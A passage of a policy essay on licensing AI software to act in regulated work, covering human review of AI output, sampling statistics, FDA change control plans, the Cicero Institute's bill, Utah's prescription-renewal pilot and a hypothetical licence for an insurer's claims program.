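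A better display may not help reviewers much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record of an agent's work to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In these studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits Green's doubts about explanations.

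### Reviews that worked better

In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists resisted most of the AI's wrong suggestions about lung samples. The AI displayed a wrong result in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the error. The pathologists were specialists doing familiar work, and they presumably had the sample in front of them, so they could check the AI's result against the evidence it had used.

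Another approach is to point reviewers to the doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who again saw AI suggestions with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate the AI was on a standard test, and a red, amber or green rating of each suggestion from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the ratings would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

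People also check more carefully after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had openly failed its tests. When a correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. With only 11 defects in the second case, the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

People also seem more willing to check decisions that are large enough to think about. Anthropic's users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Some of those rejections may only reflect a change of mind. Still, carefully reviewing one plan is more realistic than reviewing the 60 commands that carry it out, as long as something else keeps the agent to the plan.

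### How much a sample can show

When humans can't check everything, a licence may let them check a sample. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a harmful error. The chance that 250 actions in a row are fine is then 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so even a perfect reviewer would usually see no errors in 250 cases, the length of the first phase in Utah's agreement. Over the 1,250 cases in Utah's first two phases together, the chance of seeing none would still be 29%.

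Reviewers miss some errors. If they notice only half of them, they will find one error per 2,000 actions on average, and the chance of finding none in 250 actions rises to about 88%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no errors in 250 cases rules out only error rates above about 1.2%, which is 12 times the rate assumed here. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no errors found if reviewers catch every error, or 6,000 if they catch half.

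Suppose the software performs 10,000 actions a month, ten of which are harmful errors, and reviewers check a random 5% afterwards. Even if they catch every error in those 500 cases, they will find an average of one every two months, and in about 60% of months they will find none. The other errors go undetected unless somebody complains, and even the ones that reviewers find have already taken effect.

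Monthly sampling is a reasonable way to detect faults that affect many cases, but it is very poor at catching rare errors. If a bad update pushed the error rate to 2%, a monthly sample of 500 cases would contain about ten errors, and a perfect reviewer would almost certainly see at least one.

Requiring prior approval of every action would stop more errors, but reviewers would have to look at 20 times as many cases. If they caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop one or two of the ten.

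### The supervisor who takes the blame

Suppose a clinic requires a nurse practitioner to approve 400 AI-drafted prescriptions in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds for each, sees only the software's summary, and has to explain every refusal to her manager. When a patient comes to harm, the record shows that a qualified human approved the prescription. She had formal authority over the software, but the clinic had not given her the time or information she needed to exercise it.

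Green thinks policies that require human oversight shift responsibility from the agency leaders and vendors who design a system to frontline staff, who have little control over it. The leaders can then praise the algorithm when it works and point to the staff when it doesn't. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which had an algorithm for assessing job seekers and promoted it as objective and precise. When critics objected, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

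Utah doesn't hold a physician responsible if they are only the named prescriber, but this doesn't help patients if nobody else checks the prescriptions. A better rule would hold reviewers responsible for errors that a competent person could have caught with the time and information available. The licence holder would be responsible for the remaining errors, because it decides how much time and information reviewers get.

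### What a licence could require instead

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight is effective. The public would also have to review and approve the plan. Public approval of every product would be slow, but a licensing authority could require the same evidence from applicants.

Planting test errors is the most direct way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The licence holder would put known mistakes into the reviewers' queue, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and make sure they never took effect. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, then finding three real errors in a sample of 1,000 would suggest the sample contained about five. The regulator should choose the planted errors, because a company could make its reviewers look good by planting obvious ones.

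Telling reviewers what they missed might also improve their work. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. However, planted errors take time away from real cases, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

Workload limits would cap how many cases a person reviews in an hour or a shift. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 cases a month would take 833 hours, or more than five full-time jobs. A limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. In Yan's study, a model filtered the requests for one group, which saw ten instead of 18. That group approved 46% of the excessive actions, no better than people who saw all 18 requests.

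Override rates show how often reviewers reject the software's output. Reviewers should agree often with software that is usually right, though some of the guidance Green examined treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the human isn't really deciding. Rejections can also be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A regulator that demanded more overrides might get more of these errors, so it should instead ask how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. Planting errors in the output makes it possible to measure the second rate.

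Targeted sampling sends reviewers to the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose all ten of a month's errors fall among 200 patients with poor kidney function. A random sample of 500 out of 10,000 would include about ten of these patients and, on average, half an error. If reviewers checked all 200 and spent the other 300 reviews on a random sample of everyone else, reviewers who made no mistakes would find all ten errors with the same number of reviews. The random sample is still necessary because the next fault may affect patients nobody thought to target.

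## How the licences compare, and what changes when the delegate is software

Seven kinds of delegation to software, from prescription renewals to shopping agents, differ in who grants permission, who holds it and how it ends.

| Case | Who authorises | Who holds the permission | Scope limits | Supervision | Add-on safeguards | Who answers | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals in Utah | State AI office and licensing division | Doctronic | Listed drugs, renewals only | Physicians approve each renewal at first, then review afterwards, then sample | Identity checks, logs, escalation | Doctronic | Either side can end it at any time |
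| Proposed clinical licences | New federal body or state director | Developer or operating company | Listed functions or conditions | Loosens after a supervised start | Retesting; insurance and a bond in the Cicero bill | Varies among clinician, hospital, developer and company | Licensing body suspends or revokes |
| Garfield in England | Solicitors Regulation Authority | The law firm | Five reserved legal activities | Client approves each step, solicitors check | Insurance, no case law | The firm and its solicitors | Regulator acts against the firm |
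| Driverless vehicles | Transport authority | Mostly the manufacturer or another company | Listed places and conditions | Remote human on call in Germany, staged testing in California | Safety case, insurance, safe stop | Company or keeper, often through an insurer | Authority restricts, suspends or withdraws |
| Automated trading | Financial regulator | Trading firm or broker | Preset limits on price, size and volume | Live monitoring | Order blocks, kill function | The firm | Regulator acts against the firm |
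| Government decisions | Legislation or a cabinet directive | Government department | By statute, discretion or impact level | Ranges from none to a human final decision | Impact assessments, appeals | The department | A court ruling or a change in the rules |
| General-purpose agents | The user | No general licence exists | Payee, amount and expiry date | User approves payments | Authentication, signed mandates | Often unclear | User cancels the mandate |

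In every case where a public authority has granted permission, a company or public body holds it, not the software. The bill before the Iowa Legislature follows this pattern, defining the licensed provider as "a corporate or legal entity". Bressman's proposal comes closest to licensing the software itself, because each model would have its own record of tests and discipline.

Supervision only loosely matches the severity of the possible harm. A British shopper usually has to approve an online payment of £180, but in the last phase of Utah's agreement a patient could get a blood thinner without a physician ever reviewing the case. This is partly because payment rules developed to stop fraud, while Utah wrote its agreement to test whether software could save physicians' time.

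Numerical limits are most developed in trading, where a firm loses its own money if the limits fail. They are less common in government. Australia's section 6A, for example, doesn't cap how many decisions a program may make in a week, even though people on benefits can't switch to another provider.

Permission is easiest to withdraw in Utah, at least on paper, because the state needs no reason. But KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined to end the pilot when the medical board objected. An office that has set up a pilot may be reluctant to close it, so it should probably announce in advance which results would lead it to end the pilot.

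### What a licence assumes about people

Bressman and colleagues matched each part of a clinician's licence with an AI counterpart, in a table that appears in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* The table mostly covers what licensing bodies and hospitals do. A licence also relies on traits that nobody writes into it because nearly every human applicant has them. A doctor worries about losing her income, has much the same skills from day to day, treats one patient at a time, and makes mistakes that are mostly her own. Software has none of these traits by default, so its licence needs an explicit condition to replace each one.

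### Somebody with something to lose

The duties have to fall on a company, because a fine can't deter software. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, the company must name a "designated responsible official", who certifies its filings, and a physician as medical director. Both need criminal background checks, as does anyone who owns at least 10% of the company. The good-character requirement that boards normally apply to the applicant applies instead to the people behind the software.

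But neither of the named people has much to lose from a bad prescription. Being medical director doesn't by itself make a physician liable for the software's output, and one person can fill both roles.

Sharma (2025) would go further and bind individual AI engineers to a professional duty to "do no harm". She argues the market pushes companies to cut corners, and that neither consumers nor regulators can see how the product works. An engineer who could lose the right to practise would have good reason to refuse to release an unsafe system. But hundreds of people may work on one system, and the engineer who spots a fault may have no authority to delay the launch.

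CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises a proposal to place responsibility on the organisations that develop and deploy the AI instead. These organisations would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limitations, identify conflicts of interest, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm. It makes more sense to seek compensation from organisations, because few engineers could pay for an injury. Sharma's idea seems most useful for the few people who approve a release, provided the company lets them veto it.

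The insurance also has to cover claims made after the company closes. Many professional liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If a start-up closes in June, a patient it harmed in March may sue the following year and find that no insurer will pay the claim. The Cicero bill therefore requires "tail coverage", which lasts one year longer than the period in which patients can sue for malpractice.

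The bill also requires a wind-down plan. A company that fails or loses its licence must transfer its patients' data to a named custodian within 72 hours, and the state can seize its bond to carry out the plan. Such a plan matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one company's collapse could leave tens of thousands of patients without care on the same day.

### One mistaken rule in 100,000 cases

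How much insurance a company needs depends on whether its errors happen separately or together. Suppose 1,000 prescribers each handle 100 renewals a year, and ten of them follow a mistaken rule, such as treating a certain drug as safe for people with weak kidneys. If the rule causes errors in 2% of their cases, those ten make two errors each, or 20 in total.

Now suppose one system handles all 100,000 renewals and has a 1% chance of holding the same rule. The rule then has a 99% chance of causing no errors and a 1% chance of spoiling 2% of the cases, or 2,000. The expected number of errors is still 0.01 × 2,000 = 20.

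An authority that compared only averages would see no difference between the prescribers and the software, but an insurer would. The prescribers would usually make between about 5 and 35 errors in total. At $10,000 an error, an insurer would pay about $200,000 in an average year and could collect that in premiums. To cover the software, it would need to have $20 million available. The example policy in the Cicero bill has a total limit of $3 million, which would cover 15% of that.

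The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Many prescribers learned from the same textbooks, and a bad guideline can mislead all of them. The figure of 2,000 also assumes that nobody notices the fault for a year. If the renewals arrive evenly, the faulty system makes about 167 errors a month, so finding the fault after one month prevents eleven-twelfths of the harm. The fault should also be easier to find than the human errors, because the system gets one case in 50 wrong in the same way, whereas ten prescribers who make two errors each leave hardly any pattern.

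An authority could reduce the risk of the worst outcome by dividing the work between two independent systems. If each handled 50,000 renewals, a mistaken rule in one system would cause 1,000 errors instead of 2,000. The chance that at least one system had the rule would nearly double, but the chance that both had it would be only about 1 in 10,000. Much of this protection disappears if both companies rent the same underlying model, so the authority should ask each company who supplies its model.

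### Permission for software that changes

A company can change its software for every customer overnight. If a licence covers only one fixed version, the company can't fix a fault without new approval, but if it covers whatever version is running, the original tests soon become poor evidence of how the software behaves. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are a compromise that lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance.

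A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change consistent with a plan the agency has already approved.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

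- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It specifies whether the change will be automatic, how often it will happen, and whether every device will get it or only those at certain sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

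Suppose an app looks for skin cancer in photographs, and its plan allows the company to add new phone cameras. The protocol might require each new version to flag at least 95% of the cancers in 2,000 unseen photographs and to do no worse than before on any skin tone. If a version meets both conditions, the company can release it without asking. If the company also wants the app to choose treatments for rashes, it needs a new submission because that is a new use.

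The statute also requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one, it must use the existing device's version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes that the FDA hasn't reviewed individually could become the baseline for the next product.

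Missing a pass mark also has legal consequences. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can take measures such as seizure or an injunction. The August 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance keeps the same three parts. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some changes still need a new submission.

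These plans suit narrow software better than general-purpose models. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommended that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A supplier that updates a large language model may alter thousands of its abilities at once, and a company that rents the model may not know what changed. A licensing authority could require the supplier to keep the rented version fixed and give notice before retiring it. If the supplier refuses, the company can't credibly promise to control changes, and the authority should hesitate to license it for anything dangerous.

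### A limit on speed, and somewhere for the work to go

A claims handler who misreads a rule might make 20 wrong payments before anyone notices, while a program can make that many in a second. The authority can't know in advance how many payments will be wrong, but it can cap the total number the program makes before a human could intervene.

Suppose staff need four hours to notice a fault, a wrong payment costs £2,000, and the authority will accept a loss of at most £100,000. If every payment were wrong, 50 payments would reach that limit, so the program may make 50 in four hours, or about 12 an hour. If the company shows that its staff can notice a fault within an hour, the program may make 50 an hour. This gives the company a commercial reason to improve its monitoring.

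A stop control is also less useful if no one can take over the software's work. If a company switches off software that renews prescriptions, patients may run out of medicine, and staff who know this will hesitate to use the switch. The licence should therefore require the company to have enough people available to take over urgent cases.

### Autonomy in stages

A program with a good test score may still do badly with real customers, so authorities should grant autonomy in stages. Under the Cicero bill, a company can apply to move from supervised to autonomous work if its data show that performance at least matches human benchmarks.

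The bill also lets a company largely skip the provisional period if it has an unrestricted licence for a substantially similar service in another state. The director may refuse if the other state's rules protect patients materially less, or if the company wants more autonomy than it had there. But good rules elsewhere don't show that the software works for local patients. A system that did well in city hospitals may do less well with people who live three hours from a laboratory. It would be safer to let evidence from another state shorten the provisional period but not replace it.

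The authority should also be able to move a system back to an earlier stage. After a bad quarter or a major update, it could require prior approval again for a few hundred cases. The bill allows the director to restrict a licence as a penalty, and the restriction could take this form. An authority would probably use this measure sooner than a full suspension because it is milder.

### Loyalty without a conscience

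Clients also rely on a human adviser to put their interests first. An investigator can ask a doctor why she sends so many patients to her brother's pharmacy, and a guilty conscience might make her stop. With software, the pattern of recommendations is better evidence than any explanation it generates.

Under the Cicero bill, the director may compare the software's rate of recommending affiliated businesses with the regional average. If the rate is significantly higher, the law presumes unlawful steering. The company can rebut this with records showing, for example, that the affiliate was cheaper or offered better coordinated care. This test is a good substitute for conscience because it doesn't require proving anyone's motive, but it detects favouritism only after many patients have followed the advice.

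### Where software deserves lighter conditions

Some differences favour software. A doctor may not remember why she refused a renewal two years ago, but a company can keep a record of every question, every answer and the software version it used. Under the Cicero bill, an auditor could use the company's two-year record of versions to replay a patient's case. The auditor could also change one fact, such as the patient's age from 45 to 75, and see whether the decision changes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would need to run the case repeatedly.

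Two years may be too short a time to keep the evidence. The bill doesn't specify when the period starts. If it starts when a version goes live, and a patient is harmed a year later and sues two years after that, the company may already have deleted the evidence.

Software is also easy to retest. A company can run 10,000 old cases through a new version overnight, while no medical board could examine a doctor every night. One correction reaches every clinic at once, whereas getting ten prescribers to drop a mistaken rule requires finding and persuading each of them. An update can spread a new fault just as quickly, so this advantage depends on testing the correction.

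An authority could reasonably require fewer inspections and less routine human review if a company has complete logs and a good set of tests. It shouldn't reduce the insurance requirement, because anyone harmed would still need compensation.

Utah's signed agreement exempts Doctronic's software from a rule that telehealth providers must create and keep medical records and give them to patients. This is an odd exemption, because software is very good at keeping records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter about privacy, requiring Doctronic to follow the data-security policies for government bodies and forbidding it to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form.

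### Equal standards or stricter ones

People who want the same standards for software and humans argue that delay also harms people. The Cicero Institute points to closing rural hospitals and dangerous waits for diagnosis. Its bill requires software to meet the standard of a reasonably prudent professional, and presumes that a service is authorised unless somebody identifies a specific risk supported by data.

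The argument has force. Suppose clinicians make a harmful error in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and the software makes one in 8 of every 1,000. If the authority requires no more than 5, it will keep the software out, and two more people in every 1,000 will be harmed than if the software were used. Waiting may do even more harm to patients who can't see a clinician at all.

But what "equal" requires depends on which human the software is compared with. On its web page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises "the same safety and quality standards patients expect". In its May memorandum, the Office compared Doctronic's software with ordinary renewals, which often rest on little information. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had in mind a practitioner who reassesses the patient at every refill, and warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated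 treatment "for months or years". The Office and the Board could both endorse equal standards and still disagree about whether the software needs a recent blood test to renew a prescription. Holding the software to ideal practice may deny patients something better than they have now, though matching usual practice would preserve its faults.

One argument for stricter standards is that software's errors can be correlated, which can make a bad year much worse even if the average error rate is the same. Another is that software can take precautions that people don't have time for. A busy clinician can't ask every patient about 30 possible side effects, but software can do it with almost no extra effort. People normally expect more precautions when they are easy to take, so it seems fair to require software to ask these questions even though few clinicians ask them all.

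The presumption in the Cicero bill is also a problem because the company holds most of the data about its own system, which makes it hard for anyone else to identify a "data-backed" risk early on. The bill's benchmarks and provisional period partly compensate for this, but it would make more sense to start with the burden on the company and shift it once the data are available.

Much of the disagreement eases if the authority separates the standard it sets from the evidence it requires. It can hold software to the same error rate as good human practice but demand more evidence, because eight errors in 1,000 trial cases are consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 16 per 1,000. It can also add stricter protection against large losses, which individual clinicians rarely cause.

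### A licence to settle home-insurance claims

A hypothetical British insurer receives 24,000 home-insurance claims a year, each for up to £5,000, and pays an average of £1,500 per claim. Customers upload photographs and a cost estimate. A program decides whether the damage is covered, calculates its value and sends the money.

Money can fix most mistakes here, so the licence can be less strict than one for prescriptions. Customers also know when the insurer has refused to pay, but they can easily miss a settlement that is too low, because few people know what it costs to dry out a wall. The terms below let the program pay quickly but make it harder for it to underpay.

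1. The insurer holds the licence and names a senior manager who can stop the program. The customer's contract is with the insurer, which has money and a business to lose. It may buy the program from another company but can't send a customer there to complain.

2. The program may settle claims for damage or theft at one home, up to a total loss of £5,000. It must pass on anything involving injury, subsidence or suspected fraud. Related claims count together, since otherwise a £12,000 flood could become three small claims.

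3. The program may pay the customer's estimate, but only a trained claims handler may refuse a claim, delay it or offer less. An insurer will look for overpayments because it bears the cost, while an underpaid customer may never find out. American health insurance has similar rules. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) counted six states that require a qualified professional's review before an insurer can reject a claim, and a model clause from Public Citizen reserves adverse decisions for licensed professionals. The program must also refer estimates more than 20% above the insurer's price list, or customers will learn to inflate them.

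4. The customer can reopen a settlement for 12 months if more damage appears. A photograph of a wet carpet doesn't show the damp behind the skirting board.

5. The insurer tells customers that a program will handle the claim and lets them ask for a person free of charge. The Cicero bill's standard notice for supervised AI warns that human review may cost more or take longer, which could put off the people who most need it.

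6. Handlers approve the first 1,000 settlements before payment. The program may then pay up to £1,000 by itself, and up to £5,000 after another 3,000 settlements. To advance, it must underpay no more often than the handlers do. Outside assessors judge this without knowing who valued each claim, because they might otherwise be harsher on the program or too ready to trust it. If the program falls below the standard, it goes back a stage.

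7. The licence names the program's version and includes a change plan. The insurer may update prices and accept new photograph formats if the new version passes a test on 2,000 past claims. A new type of claim or a new underlying model needs the regulator's approval. Each new version handles only 5% of claims for its first two weeks, so a bad one would reach about 50 customers instead of 1,000.

8. The program may make at most 200 payments a day, worth no more than £300,000, which is about twice a normal working day. It may pay any one bank account only twice a year without a handler's approval, because a fraudster who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly. After a storm, honest claims will exceed the daily limit, so the manager may raise it for one day once staff have checked a sample.

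9. The insurer keeps enough handlers to deal with urgent claims within one working day if the program stops. Otherwise a family with no heating would bear the cost of the stop, and the manager would hesitate to order it.

10. The insurer sets aside £2.4 million that remains available to customers if it leaves the market. This would cover a shortfall of £2,000 in 5% of a year's claims, or 1,200 settlements. The 5% is a judgement, and the regulator could lower it if the insurer shows that it finds faults quickly.

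11. The insurer keeps the photographs, the decision and the program's version for seven years after each settlement. Customers usually have six years to sue over a contract, and the extra year means the evidence survives a claim made on the last day.

12. The regulator plants test errors among the claims that handlers review, since their approval is worth little if they miss most mistakes. When the insurer finds a fault in the program, it must search its records for everyone affected and pay them without waiting for complaints. Few insurers could do this for a human handler's mistaken habit, but here the logs make it cheap.

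13. The regulator can suspend the licence immediately, and the insurer can appeal afterwards. Suspension is automatic if assessors find underpayment in more than 5% of a monthly sample of at least 400 settlements. Fixing the figure in advance spares the regulator from having to decide, under pressure from the insurer, whether the results are bad enough.
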